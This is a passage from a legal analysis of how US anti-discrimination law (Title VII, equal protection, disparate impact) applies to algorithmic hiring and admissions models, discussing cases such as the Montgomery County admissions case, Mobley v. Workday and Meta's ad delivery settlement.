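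Separate cutoffs (design 6) closely fit that description. In the hiring example, the cutoffs are 55% for group A and 35% for group B, so an applicant from A who scores 50% loses an interview that an applicant from B with the same score would get. If the groups are men and women, or two races, the applicant from A has a claim under the general ban on disparate treatment even without section 703(l), and after *Ames* it doesn't matter whether A is the majority.

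Whether a learned score is an "employment related test" matters mainly when the employer has a defence to Title VII's general ban on discrimination. Title VII has a limited exception for affirmative action, but section 703(l), which bans separate cutoffs for different groups on such tests, has no exception of its own. An employer might argue that the affirmative action exception still applies because the 1991 Act expressly preserved lawful affirmative action. The counterargument is that Congress can hardly have banned separate cutoffs in one clause and allowed them through another.

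The statute does not define "tests". A timed puzzle or recorded interview scored by a model is a test in the ordinary sense, because applicants do something and the model marks it. A score calculated from a CV is harder to classify. The applicant has answered no questions, and Congress used the broader phrase "employment practice" elsewhere in the same Act, which suggests that "tests" covers less. But the employer uses a CV score just as it would use an exam mark, to rank people and apply a cutoff, and Congress was trying to stop employers from changing cutoffs by race. A CV score therefore seems more likely to count as a test where the model produces a number and the employer applies a cutoff to it, though an employer could reasonably argue the opposite.

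Section 703(l) has limits even for conventional exams. In *Hayden v. County of Nassau* (1999), the federal appeals court in New York considered a police entrance exam with 25 sections. The county counted only nine of them, partly to reduce the disadvantage to Black candidates. The court found no violation, because the county marked everyone on the same nine sections with the same cutoff. It distinguished choosing what to measure from adjusting results by race.

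Deleting the protected attribute (design 1) removes the most direct evidence of disparate treatment. Congress defined sex in 1978 to include pregnancy, so removing that attribute means deleting any column that records pregnancies as well as the column headed "sex". Deletion does not protect an employer who keeps some other column in order to exclude a group.

An audit (design 2) doesn't change anyone's score, so it doesn't by itself give an applicant a disparate treatment claim. The employer's response to the audit could, since the Supreme Court held in *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009) that a city had discriminated by discarding the results of a promotion exam because they differed by race.

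### Proxies that training finds and proxies that people choose

Evolv's system for Xerox learned through training how much weight to give commuting distance, and nobody had selected that factor for its connection with race. A rejected applicant could bring a disparate impact claim over such a model, but she would struggle to show disparate treatment, since no person had made a decision because of race. Disparate treatment depends on the reasons of the people who build and use the model, even if the model can in effect reconstruct race from other facts.

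The law treats a neutral fact differently when someone chooses it for its effect on a group. In *Hazen Paper Co. v. Biggins* (1993), a company dismissed a 62-year-old man shortly before his pension rights became secure. Pension status depended on years of service, which tend to rise with age but are not the same thing, so the Supreme Court held that dismissing someone to avoid paying a pension is not automatically age discrimination. It left open a claim against an employer who targets people with a certain pension status on the assumption that they are older. By the same reasoning, an employer who penalizes long hair in order to hire fewer women has treated applicants differently because of sex, even if the data doesn't record their sex.

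The leading case on hidden purposes in decisions by public bodies is *Village of Arlington Heights v. Metropolitan Housing Development Corp.* (1977). A Chicago suburb had refused to rezone land for racially integrated housing, and the challengers failed to prove that race was a reason. The Court confirmed the rule from *Washington v. Davis* and described the kinds of evidence that can reveal a discriminatory purpose. Xinis lists the history of the decision, the events leading up to it, the official record, any departure from normal procedure, and whether the policy weighs more heavily on one race. Challengers need not prove that race was the main reason, but as Hardiman explains, a government can avoid liability by proving that it would have made the same decision without the improper purpose.

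A government can know that a policy will disadvantage a group without intending that effect. Massachusetts gave military veterans an absolute preference for many civil service jobs at a time when more than 98% of the state's veterans were men. In *Personnel Administrator of Massachusetts v. Feeney* (1979), the Court upheld the preference. Legislators knew that it would exclude women, but a challenger had to show that they adopted it at least partly "because of" that effect and not merely "in spite of" it. If a city learns from an audit that its model for allocating flats selects fewer women, but uses it anyway because it predicts need well, the city acts in spite of the disparity. It would act because of the disparity if an official kept a variable in the model so that fewer women would qualify.

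Discriminatory purpose can be hard to prove even when officials have spoken crudely. The Montgomery County Board of Education's *Brief in Opposition* (2026) cites *Mullin v. Doe*, a 2026 Supreme Court ruling on the end of temporary protection for Haitians in the United States. Although the challengers relied on openly derogatory remarks about Haiti and Haitians, the Court found that they were unlikely to prove race was a motive, because the government had a strong race-neutral explanation. A developer's records may be better evidence of purpose than speeches, because a design memo or a training objective can specify exactly which disparity someone wanted to change.

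### The school admissions cases

Since 2020, parents in several cities have sued over neutral admissions rules that school boards allegedly adopted to change the racial make-up of selective schools. These cases are the closest precedents for an attribute-blind model because the schools also replaced one set of neutral criteria with another.

The school board of Fairfax County, Virginia, dropped the entrance exam for Thomas Jefferson High School and reserved places for the best pupils at each middle school. The Asian American share of offers fell from about 73% to 54%. A trial judge found that the board had meant to change the school's racial make-up, but the majority of a Fourth Circuit panel reversed that judgment in *Coalition for TJ v. Fairfax County School Board* (King, 2023). Asian American pupils made up about 49% of applicants, so they still received more than their proportionate share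 of offers. The majority also found no evidence that could prove an intent to harm them.

The majority rejected the trial judge's before-and-after comparison. Judge Toby Heytens, who agreed with the result, had argued earlier in the case that such a comparison makes last year's numbers a minimum, so a government could hardly ever replace a policy that was itself unfair to some group. Judge Allison Rushing warned in dissent that if only a group's final share matters, officials could deliberately work against a successful group as long as they did not push it below the others. Somin (2026), a law professor whose wife was one of the lawyers for the Virginia parents, makes a similar criticism in *Supreme Court Will Hear Case on "Facially Neutral" Discrimination Against Asian Students*.

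A Boston case made Rushing's concern more concrete. The city had changed admissions to three selective schools, and the trial judge found that three of the seven school committee members had some racial animus and that the committee had chosen the plan precisely for its racial effects. The First Circuit still ruled for the city, because the challengers had not shown a sufficient effect on white and Asian American pupils as groups. Justices Samuel Alito and Clarence Thomas wanted to hear both the Virginia and the Boston cases, but the Supreme Court declined to hear either in 2024.

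Other appeals courts have been more receptive to challengers. In New York, a revised programme for low-income pupils made some Asian American applicants ineligible for about a fifth of the places at specialised high schools, although in some years more Asian American pupils were admitted overall. The Second Circuit held in 2024 that the overall number admitted did not defeat a claim by the individuals the rule had made ineligible.

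The Philadelphia case, decided in February 2026, is the most instructive for people who build models. The school district gave automatic admission to qualified applicants from six zip codes, while qualified applicants from elsewhere had to enter a lottery. Five of the six had majority Black and Hispanic populations. The head of the district's research office said her staff had picked the areas that sent the fewest pupils to the four schools and had not considered race. But the district had published a goal of raising the Black and Hispanic share of qualified pupils from 33.8% to at least 52%, and its chief of equity testified that race was always a consideration when the district updated its admissions criteria.

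Hardiman faulted the trial judge for focusing on how the district had implemented the policy and paying too little attention to why it wanted the policy. The Third Circuit held that a jury or judge could reasonably find that the district had discriminated, and it sent the case back without deciding that question itself. An engineer who tunes a model without seeing any racial data could be in the same position as the research office. Her ignorance would not rule out a finding of discrimination if the people who commissioned the model had a racial purpose.

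### The Montgomery County case

Montgomery County, Maryland, runs four selective programmes for children aged about 11 to 14, two in science and mathematics and two in the humanities. In 2013–14, Asian Americans made up 14.8% of the county's pupils but held nearly half the places in these programmes. Black and Hispanic children made up nearly half of the county's pupils but held less than 15% of the places. In a 2016 report, the consultants Metis Associates recommended changes, including comparing pupils with others from similar backgrounds.

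In 2017, the county began testing a new process that considered every fifth-grade pupil, not only those whose parents applied, and took into account whether a child already had a group of similarly able classmates. The county later compared test scores only among schools with similar levels of poverty. During the debate, one board member said that a "blind" expansion would leave the county in the same place and that it needed "controls". A group of mainly Asian American parents, the Association for Education Fairness, sued in September 2020. Xinis allowed the suit to proceed, finding it plausible that the county had set out to change the racial balance.

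Meanwhile the pandemic had made the county's in-person aptitude test impractical, and officials replaced it with a lottery. Pupils qualify through good grades, reading ability and a score at or above the 85th percentile in reading or mathematics, again relative to schools with similar levels of poverty. According to the Association for Education Fairness' *Petition for Writ of Certiorari* (2026), its request for a Supreme Court hearing, pupils at the wealthiest group of schools needed a mathematics score at the 93rd percentile of the whole county, while pupils at the poorest group needed the 60th. Asian American pupils disproportionately attend the wealthier schools.

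The parents amended their complaint to challenge the lottery, and Xinis dismissed it in 2022. Following Heytens, she compared the Asian American share of admitted pupils with the Asian American share of the applicant pool, which was the whole fifth grade because the county considered everyone. Her figures cover the last year of the old process and the first year of the lottery:

| School and programme | Pool, 2020–21 | Admitted, 2020–21 | Pool, 2021–22 | Admitted, 2021–22 |
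|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roberto Clemente (science) | 21.9% | 44.4% | 16.5% | 29.3% |
| Takoma Park (science) | 16.1% | 35.4% | 13.2% | 20.8% |
| Martin Luther King Jr. (humanities) | 21.9% | 24.3% | 16.5% | 32.0% |
| Eastern (humanities) | 16.1% | 23.9% | 13.2% | 22.3% |

Asian American pupils made up a larger share of those admitted than of the pool at every school in both years, so there was no discriminatory effect under Xinis's test. In a before-and-after comparison, their share of admitted pupils fell at three schools and rose at one, although the Montgomery County Board of Education told the Supreme Court that it had risen at two. Part of the fall reflects a smaller pool. Relative to the pool, Asian American representation declined in both science programmes and increased in both humanities programmes.

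Xinis also dismissed the case because the parents had not plausibly alleged a discriminatory purpose. Different officials had designed the lottery under the pressure of the pandemic, and the final selection was random. She considered the earlier process relevant history, but applied a Supreme Court precedent that past discrimination does not taint every later policy.

The Fourth Circuit affirmed the dismissal of *Association for Education Fairness v. Montgomery County Board of Education* on 3 February 2026, one day after the Philadelphia decision. The parents conceded that they could not meet the standard in *Coalition for TJ*, which bound the judges. Their claim therefore lacked an "essential element", and the court did not examine purpose separately.

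The parents then asked the Supreme Court whether a challenger must show a discriminatory effect before a court may consider evidence of intent. The school board replied that no court requires that order, that all four appeals courts require some discriminatory effect, and that *Coalition for TJ* treated the applicant-pool comparison as one possible kind of proof. On 19 October 2026 the Court took the case, *Association for Education Fairness v. Montgomery County Board of Education* (2026), but on a narrower question. It will decide whether someone who challenges a neutral admissions policy must show that the targeted racial group as a whole suffered a disparate impact relative to its share of the applicant pool.

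On 6 November the Court gave the parents until 10 December to file their main brief and the board until 19 January 2027. Modan (2026) reported in *Supreme Court takes case on K-12 admissions policies* that the justices would hear the case in the term that began in October, so a decision is likely by summer 2027. Winning would only revive the parents' lawsuit, as Balingit reported, and they might still lose on the question of purpose.

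### What the ruling could mean for a public body's model

Suppose a state agency is the employer in the hiring example, and groups A and B are racial groups. Its original model gives A 150 of the 200 interview places, or 75%, although A makes up 60% of applicants. To narrow the gap, the agency trains a new attribute-blind model, which gives A 130 places, or 65%. A rejected applicant from A sues, and she has emails in which managers say they wanted fewer people from A.

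If the justices approve the applicant-pool test, she loses despite the emails, because A's 65% of the places still exceeds its 60% of the applicants. The agency could cut A's places further, to 120, without facing strict scrutiny. Both groups would then have a selection rate of 20%. Because a group's share of places matches its share of applicants whenever selection rates are equal, the test would make equal rates a safe harbour for public bodies that reached them by neutral means. Separate racial cutoffs would get no protection, because they openly classify applicants by race.

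A benchmark that looks objective can give different results depending on whom the court counts. Group A has 65% of the places, which is more than its share of all applicants but less than its 69% share of qualified applicants (180 of 260). Philadelphia used another comparison, between the pupils it admitted and those who qualified under its new criteria, which cannot reveal any effect of the criteria. In March 2026 a trial judge in another Boston case compared pupils with the city's school-age population.

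The justices could instead reject the applicant-pool test but continue to require some effect, as the Second and Third Circuits do. An effect on individuals would be easy to show when the policy is a model. An expert could run the old and new models on the same 1,000 applicants and list everyone from A whom only the old model selected. The list would have at least 20 people. The case would then depend on purpose, and the training objective might be the best evidence of it. A penalty on the gap between racial groups shows that the developer wanted to change the groups' results. The dispute over designs 3 to 5 is mainly about whether that amounts to acting "because of" the harm to A. Hardiman reasoned that when places are limited, raising one group's share necessarily lowers another's.

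A broader ruling could make purpose sufficient by itself. Some appeals courts already treat unequal effects only as evidence of purpose, and Alito has written that the Supreme Court never made them a separate requirement. The justices could answer the question they wrote without going that far. If they did go that far, the agency could no longer defend its model by pointing to the final shares. A claimant would still need an injury of her own, but Hardiman accepts that having to compete in a race-based system can be one. The agency could still argue that it would have adopted the same model for other reasons, such as better predictions.

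Under either ruling for the parents, an agency with a proven racial purpose would have to satisfy strict scrutiny, and evidence of a gap would not be enough to do so. The agency would have a stronger case if it could prove that its own assessors had marked down qualified people from B because of their race, since it would then be correcting identified discrimination. If the groups were men and women, the less demanding test for sex would apply.

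### Why private firms are affected less directly

The Montgomery County case concerns the Constitution, which does not govern a private company's hiring. Title VII does, but it does not require the kind of proof now in dispute. A person who alleges disparate treatment has to show that the employer treated her worse because of a protected attribute, and has never had to show that her group received less than its share of the jobs. In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), the Supreme Court refused to let an employer excuse a discriminatory test by pointing to a good overall result for the group. A ruling in the Montgomery County case would therefore not give private employers a safe harbour if the school board won, or create a new claim against them if the parents did.

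The reasoning could still affect private firms. Courts borrow constitutional ideas about intent when interpreting Title VII, so an opinion that treats narrowing a racial gap as a racial purpose would help people who challenge similar models at private employers. The Office of Legal Counsel already takes that view of race-neutral measures. Law360's *Justices Poised To Scrutinize Bias Test Disfavored By Trump* noted that the ruling could affect how disparate impact operates in employment. It would affect private universities and other recipients of federal money sooner, because Title VI follows the constitutional standard.

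Companies that sell models to public bodies have a more immediate reason for concern. If a school district buys a ranking model and the seller promised a particular racial balance in its documentation, a challenger can use that promise as evidence of the district's reasons for buying the model.

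## Disparate impact and the duty to examine outcomes

Under the disparate impact rule in Title VII, an employer can break the law without using a protected attribute or intending to exclude anyone. Employers and developers therefore have a legal reason to measure how their models affect each group. Federal agencies largely stopped enforcing this rule in 2025 and 2026, but they cannot repeal the statutes behind it. Job applicants are relying on it in a lawsuit against Workday that could cover millions of people.

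### From Griggs to Inclusive Communities

Duke Power, the defendant in *Griggs*, had confined Black employees at its plant in Draper, North Carolina, to the Labor department, where the highest-paying jobs paid less than the lowest-paying jobs in the four operating departments. It dropped that policy in 1965. On the day Title VII took effect, it began requiring new employees in the operating departments to pass two aptitude tests as well as finish high school. In the 1960 census, 34% of white men and 12% of Black men in North Carolina had finished high school. Employees who had never met the new requirements were doing their jobs well, and the Supreme Court treated this as evidence that the requirements were unnecessary.

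In *Albemarle Paper Co. v. Moody* (1975), the Court looked more closely at an employer's proof that its tests predicted good work. Shortly before trial, a paper mill had hired an industrial psychologist to compare test scores with supervisors' rankings of their staff. The supervisors' standard was so vague that nobody could tell which parts of the job they had considered, and the Court rejected the study. A model trained on supervisors' ratings could fail for the same reason, however well it predicts them. The Court also held that a claimant could defeat a valid test by showing that another method would serve the employer without a similar racial effect, which is the origin of the less discriminatory alternative.

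The Court made these claims much harder to win in *Wards Cove Packing Co. v. Atonio* (1989). Alaskan salmon canneries employed mostly Filipino and Alaska Native workers in unskilled jobs and mostly white workers in better-paid ones. The majority held that comparing the two workforces did not prove disparate impact, because the relevant comparison was with qualified people in the labour market. Claimants also had to identify the particular practice that caused a disparity. Employers only had to produce some evidence of a business reason, which the claimant then had to disprove.

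In 1991 Congress put the burden of proving business necessity back on the employer. It still required claimants to identify a particular practice, except where the parts of a decision process cannot be separated for analysis. A model that combines hundreds of facts into one score seems to fit that exception, so a claimant could probably challenge the whole model without proving which fact caused the disparity. Claimants can recover lost pay and obtain an order to change the practice, but unlike victims of intentional discrimination, they cannot recover damages for distress or punitive damages.

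The Fair Housing Act contains no such detailed provisions, and the Supreme Court did not decide whether it covered disparate impact until *Texas Department of Housing and Community Affairs v. Inclusive Communities Project* (2015). A non-profit group accused the state of steering tax credits for affordable homes towards Black neighbourhoods. The state had approved credits for 49.7% of the proposed homes for non-elderly people in areas where under 10% of residents were white, but for 37.4% in areas where at least 90% were. Five justices held that the Act covers disparate impact. They also required claimants to show that a specific policy had caused the disparity, and warned that liability based on an unexplained gap alone could push developers and officials towards racial quotas. The trial court then ruled against the group because it could not link the gap to a specific policy.

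### The hiring example under the three steps

A rejected applicant from group B would begin by identifying a practice and showing that it causes a disparity. Here the practice is interviewing only the people whom the model scores at 45% or more. Dividing group B's selection rate by group A's gives

12.5 / 25 = 0.5,

which is well below the 0.8 in the four-fifths rule. The EEOC and other federal agencies published that rule in 1978 as a rough guide to which employers to investigate, and courts do not treat it as the boundary of the law. It works badly with small numbers. If an employer interviewed 3 of 12 applicants from A and 1 of 8 from B, the ratio would also be 0.5, but interviewing one more person from B would remove the gap entirely.

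Courts therefore also ask whether chance could explain the result. With equal selection rates, B would have received 80 of the 200 places, but it received 50. That shortfall is about 4.8 standard deviations, or 4.8 times the typical variation due to chance, and courts have commonly treated more than two or three as significant. This test has the opposite weakness, because it picks up tiny differences when the numbers are large. If a model selected 20% of 100,000 men and 19% of 100,000 women, the ratio would be 0.95, but the gap would be about 5.6 standard deviations. Automated screening often involves numbers of that size, so the two measures will often give conflicting results for the same model.

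The employer can then try to prove that the model is job-related and consistent with business necessity. The model's 200 selections included 160 qualified people, compared with about 52 in a random draw. This is strong evidence that the model predicts the assessors' ratings, but the employer would still have to show that those ratings measure what the job requires. Scholars disagree about how much predictive accuracy should count. *Big Data's Disparate Impact* (Barocas and Selbst, 2016) argues that an accurate model would usually pass this test if the outcome it predicted was itself job-related. *Data-Driven Discrimination at Work* (Kim, 2017) objects that this makes the defence nearly automatic for a system built by searching for correlations. It proposes that employers should have to prove that the data and the model are free of the biases that produce misleading correlations. Kim's position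 is closer to *Albemarle*, where the Court examined how the supervisors had produced the ratings.

If the employer succeeds, the applicant can still win with an alternative. Suppose her expert retrains the model on the same records and obtains the results in the right-hand columns:

| | Original, A | Original, B | Alternative, A | Alternative, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selected | 150 | 50 | 135 | 65 |
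| Qualified people among those selected | 120 | 40 | 108 | 52 |
| Selection rate | 25% | 12.5% | 22.5% | 16.25% |

Both models find 160 qualified people, so the employer loses nothing by switching. The alternative's ratio is 0.72, which still fails the four-fifths rule, but Title VII requires only that the alternative have a smaller disparate impact. If the employer refuses to adopt it, the applicant should win.

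The practical weakness in the plaintiff's case is that she needs the training records, computing power and an expert before she can offer any alternative. The developer could have searched for one cheaply before releasing the model, but the statute refers only to an employer that "refuses" an alternative and doesn't expressly require anyone to look for one before being sued.

### Why equally accurate models can differ

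The original model makes 140 mistakes about 1,000 applicants, selecting 40 unqualified people and rejecting 100 qualified ones, so its accuracy is 86%. The alternative also makes 140 mistakes, but some of them affect different people. Computer scientists use the term "model multiplicity" for the existence of equally accurate models that make different predictions. One model may rely more on earlier job titles and another on length of experience, and small choices, such as the arbitrary settings from which training starts, can push a model towards either pattern.

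In the hiring example, the employer hired three fewer qualified people when it equalised the selection rates, because it had to go further down its own ranking of people from B. But that ranking depends on estimated probabilities, and different estimates may rank people from B more accurately. A developer can hardly ever know that it has found the best possible model, and until it has, it may be able to reduce a disparity without selecting fewer qualified people.

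*Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (Black, Koepke and colleagues, 2024) argues that because equally accurate models with smaller disparities usually exist and developers are best placed to find them, the law should require developers and deployers to make a reasonable search for them before using a model in hiring, lending or housing. The paper would also let a court count the lack of a search against a defendant. A disparity that a firm could have removed at little cost is hard to call a business necessity. This is a persuasive reading of the doctrine's purpose, but it shifts to the employer part of the burden of proving an alternative, which Congress placed on the claimant.

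### What a search involves and where it stops

A developer first chooses a measure of performance and decides how much performance, if any, it will give up. It then trains many candidate models. It can change the random starting settings, leave out some inputs, change the limit on the model's complexity, or add a penalty for the gap between groups. It tests each candidate on records not used in training, discards those that perform too poorly, and compares the groups' selection rates under each remaining model. None of the candidates needs to use anyone's sex or race as an input, but the developer needs that information to make the comparison. The smallest gap among several hundred candidates will be partly due to luck, so the developer should test the selected model again on new records.

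In *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (2025), Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas examined what such a search can prove. When the outcomes for a fixed set of people are already known, someone can nearly always construct a model that does better on that set. In the hiring example, the expert could write a rule that swaps one unqualified person selected from A for one qualified person rejected from B. The new rule would make fewer mistakes and have a smaller gap on these applicants, but that doesn't show how it would perform on next year's. They concluded that a purely numerical definition of a less discriminatory model would not work and that courts would need a standard of reasonableness.

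Laufer and colleagues also show mathematically that the base rates in each group limit which combinations of accuracy and disparity are possible. With unlimited interview places and a perfect model, the employer would select 30% of A and 20% of B. To equalise those rates, it would have to make at least 40 mistakes, for instance by selecting 40 unqualified people from B, so no model with equal rates could be more than 96% accurate. The actual model is 86% accurate, well below this limit, so the limit does not prevent the employer from reducing the disparity without losing accuracy. Finding the best model within the limit is computationally hard in general, meaning no known method is fast in every case, but they found that simple searches that need little computation often work well.

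In lending, an alternative that serves the lender equally well and narrows the gap between groups may leave borrowers worse off, including those in the disadvantaged group. Courts that consider only the firm's needs and the size of the gap would miss this harm.

*Operationalizing the Search for Less Discriminatory Alternatives in Fair Lending* (Gillis, Meursault and Ustun, 2024) presents a method for testing whether a less discriminatory alternative to a lender's model exists. It treats the lender's performance requirements as hard limits and uses exact optimisation to find the model with the smallest disparity that meets them. The result is either a less discriminatory model, which a claimant could show to a court, or a certificate that none exists, which a lender could show. The certificate covers only linear models, which add up weighted facts about the borrower, so it does not rule out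 a better model that is more complex.

*Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* gives a rule for deciding when a developer has searched long enough. The developer retrains a model repeatedly until further attempts are very unlikely to bring more than a stated improvement. Following the rule could be useful evidence of a good-faith search, but only for the kind of retraining the developer tried. A developer who kept retraining on the same biased labels could satisfy the rule without learning that a different label would have removed most of the disparity.

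### Meta's housing advertisements

Meta's 2022 settlement with the Justice Department led to one of the few systems required to meet numerical targets for outcomes. Meta's software predicts which users will respond to an advertisement and shows it mainly to them. A landlord could aim an advertisement at everyone in a city, and the software could still deliver it mostly to white users. The Justice Department alleged both disparate treatment and disparate impact.

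In January 2023 Meta introduced its Variance Reduction System. While an advertisement is running, the system compares the sex and estimated race of the people who have seen it with those of everyone eligible to see it. It measures these for each audience as a whole, and Meta estimates race from surnames and postcodes. If the two audiences differ too much, the system adjusts Meta's bids to show the advertisement to further users. By the end of 2023, the difference had to be no more than 10% by sex for 91.7% of housing advertisements and by estimated race or ethnicity for 81.0%. If half the eligible users were women, for example, women would have to account for roughly 40% to 60% of the views.

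Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025) tested the system from outside with real advertisements in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*. The differences between audiences shrank, but advertisers paid more for each person reached, so the same budget reached fewer people. Meta's targets were based on views, so it could meet them without informing more people from the disadvantaged group about a flat. Laufer and colleagues described the same problem in lending. The researchers also tested a simpler method that narrowed the gap, reached more people in every group and cost advertisers less.

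The settlement was due to end on 27 June 2026 and does not oblige Meta to keep the system after that date.

### Mobley v. Workday

Meta itself chose who saw each advertisement. A company that sells hiring software can argue that its customers make the decisions, and Workday has relied heavily on that argument in its defence. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, says he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's platform and every employer rejected him. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024) mentions an application he sent at 12:55 a.m. and a rejection that arrived at 1:50 a.m. He sued Workday in 2023, but not the employers.

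Title VII and the federal statutes on age and disability define an employer to include "any agent" of an employer. Judge Rita Lin held that a software company can be an agent if its customers have handed it a job that employers traditionally do themselves, such as rejecting applicants. She contrasted Workday's tools, which allegedly recommend some applicants and reject others, with a spreadsheet. An employer could use a spreadsheet to sort applicants by date of birth and discard everyone over 40, but the spreadsheet's maker would not be an agent, because the program takes no part in choosing whom to hire.

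Lin also worried about a gap in liability. She asked Workday's lawyer to imagine a vendor that secretly programmed its tool to reject graduates of historically Black colleges. The lawyer accepted that an employer who knew nothing about it could not be liable for intentional discrimination. It seemed that nobody would be liable unless the vendor was an agent.

Lin dismissed the claim that Workday was an employment agency, because Mobley had found the vacancies himself. She also dismissed his claims of intentional discrimination, because knowing that a tool has unequal effects is different from intending them. For the remaining claim, disparate impact, Mobley had to identify a practice and allege facts suggesting that it caused a significant disparity. Lin thought that so many rejections, from employers in different industries with only Workday in common, were enough for the claim to proceed.

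Mobley's rejections alone would be weak evidence of discrimination. The claimants say that employers received more than 356 million applications through Workday in 2024 and made more than 27 million offers, or about one offer for every 13 applications (Dayton's BIN 1340, *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action*, 2026). If every application had the same independent chance of an offer, about 1 in 2,700 people who applied 100 times would never receive one. Among millions of applicants, many people would have Mobley's experience even if the software were fair. The claimants need data on how the tools scored different groups.

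In May 2025 Lin allowed other applicants over 40 to join the age claim. *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025) describes Candidate Skills Match, a tool that compares the skills in an application with those in the job posting and reports the match to the employer as strong, good, fair or low. Workday argued that it did not recommend anyone. Lin answered that a tool can take part in a decision even if it cannot reject people automatically, and that whether the tools disadvantaged older applicants was a question common to the whole group.

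Lin extended the case in June 2026. Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026) reported her holding that California's anti-discrimination law can apply to Workday's conduct at its California headquarters even when the applicant and the job are elsewhere. She also refused to dismiss a claim that the software screens out disabled people through proxies such as gaps in employment history. But she dismissed a claim on behalf of Asian American applicants because the claimants had not followed the right procedure to add it.

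On 14 September 2026 the claimants asked to represent nationwide classes of applicants. They allege that Workday trains its software on data about each employer's existing workforce, which could teach it to prefer similar people. Workday denies this. On 10 November it opposed the classes and asked Lin to break up the age group, which more than 15,000 people had joined. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises its arguments. Workday says that two companies built the three disputed features on different data, that each customer decides whether to switch them on, and that most of the 15,000 have no evidence that any feature scored them. It also says the claimants reported the same rejections and silences from the 112 employers that had enabled a feature as from nearly 500 that had not.

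That last comparison rests on the claimants' own accounts, which cannot show whether older and younger applicants fared differently. If it held for applicants generally, it would damage the claim, because a disparity that appears without the software is unlikely to be caused by it. Workday says the claimants' expert did not analyse age at all because the data the company handed over contains no ages. When a developer keeps no record of a protected attribute, it is difficult for the developer to audit its system and for anyone else to prove a disparity.

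Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027. No court has yet found that Workday's tools discriminate, and her view of agents does not bind other courts. If they adopt it, a developer whose model filters applicants could be sued directly over the model's effects, regardless of who makes the final decision under the developer's contracts.

### The federal withdrawal

While this case went forward, the federal government was abandoning the theory behind it. In Executive Order 14281, signed on 23 April 2025, President Trump told agencies to eliminate disparate impact liability as far as the law allows. On 10 December 2025 the Justice Department removed this liability from its rules under Title VI, which governs recipients of federal money. National Law Review's *Federal Enforcement of Disparate Impact Is Receding* (2026) lists similar rules from the departments of the Interior, Transportation,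 Agriculture and Labor between May and July 2026. ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026) reports that the Education Department followed on 23 July with a rule that took effect immediately, without public comment. These changes matter because the Supreme Court held in *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001) that private people cannot sue to enforce the Title VI rules on disparate impact. If a university's admissions model rejected applicants of one race more often without anyone intending it, those applicants could not sue under Title VI, and these agencies would no longer act.

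The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau published a rule in April 2026 that removed the "effects test", under which a lender had to justify a neutral practice that disproportionately harmed a protected group. Fair housing groups sued over the rule in May, and it took effect in July. Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) explains that lenders remain liable for disparate treatment, including the use of neutral facts as proxies. The Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair business practices, has also abandoned disparate impact cases, arguing that they exceed its powers and in effect make companies decide by race, according to Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases*. The housing department proposed in January 2026 to delete its disparate impact regulations and leave the standard to the courts.

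The EEOC told its staff in September 2025 to close pending complaints that rested on disparate impact. In October 2026 it voted to withdraw its 2012 guidance on screening applicants with criminal histories (Colvin, 2026, *EEOC votes to rescind Obama-era conviction and arrest record guidance*). It has also sent the White House a proposal to withdraw decades-old guidelines that help employers avoid unintended discrimination in hiring, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. That description fits the 1978 guidelines, which contain the four-fifths rule. Withdrawing them would remove a convenient benchmark, but courts could still compare selection rates and test whether the differences are statistically significant.

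In December 2026 the EEOC voted 2–1 to stop requiring large companies to report the race, ethnicity and sex of their workers each year, as NPR's *Trump's EEOC overturns 1966 rule* (2026) reported. Those reports helped the agency decide where to look for discrimination, but they could not show how a model treated applicants because they cover only people already employed.

### Claims and state rules that remain

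Neither the executive order nor the Justice Department's June 2026 opinion changed the statutes, so what remains depends mostly on whether a private person can sue:

| Area | Federal agencies | Private disparate impact claims |
|---|---|---|
| Employment: race, sex, religion, national origin | EEOC has withdrawn | Allowed by the text of Title VII |
| Employment: age | EEOC has withdrawn | Allowed for employees; courts disagree about applicants |
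| Housing and mortgages | Housing department is withdrawing | Allowed since *Inclusive Communities* |
| Other credit | Consumer finance regulator rejects them | Unsettled |
| Schools and other recipients of federal money | Departments have removed their rules | Not allowed since 2001 |

Age claims are weaker than other disparate-impact claims, even where courts allow them. Under *Smith v. City of Jackson* (2005), an employer can defend a practice by showing that it relied on a reasonable factor other than age, and need not prove business necessity. Two federal appeals courts have held that the age statute protects only existing employees, not job applicants, from disparate impact. Judge Lin disagreed, and the claims of the 15,000 people in the Workday age group depend on her reading being upheld.

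Private claims are a poor substitute for a regulator in detecting discrimination. A rejected applicant seldom knows that a model scored her, and she cannot see how it scored anyone else. The EEOC could demand an employer's records before anyone had proved discrimination. But a private lawsuit can be much larger than an agency's case, as the one against Workday is, and an employer cannot rely on a change in federal policy to end it.

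The retreat also makes it harder to decide whether to run an audit. National Law Review points out that the same agencies can still use unequal results as evidence of intentional discrimination, and advises employers to have lawyers direct their analyses so that the results stay confidential. Venable expects some lenders outside the mortgage market to test less, partly because their records could help people who say that a model was changed at their expense. An employer that never measures its selection rates avoids creating such a record, but it loses the chance to find a better model before a claimant does and may be worse off under state law.

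California has gone furthest in rewarding audits. Since October 2025, its employment regulations have applied expressly to automated decision systems. A court or agency may consider whether an employer tested for bias, how good and how recent the testing was, and what the employer did about the results. Employers must keep the relevant records for four years. The regulations also treat a company as an employer's agent if it performs a traditional employer function, such as screening applicants, even through software. This rule is close to Lin's reading of federal law, and it leaves Workday less room to dispute that it is an agent under the state claims she allowed in June.

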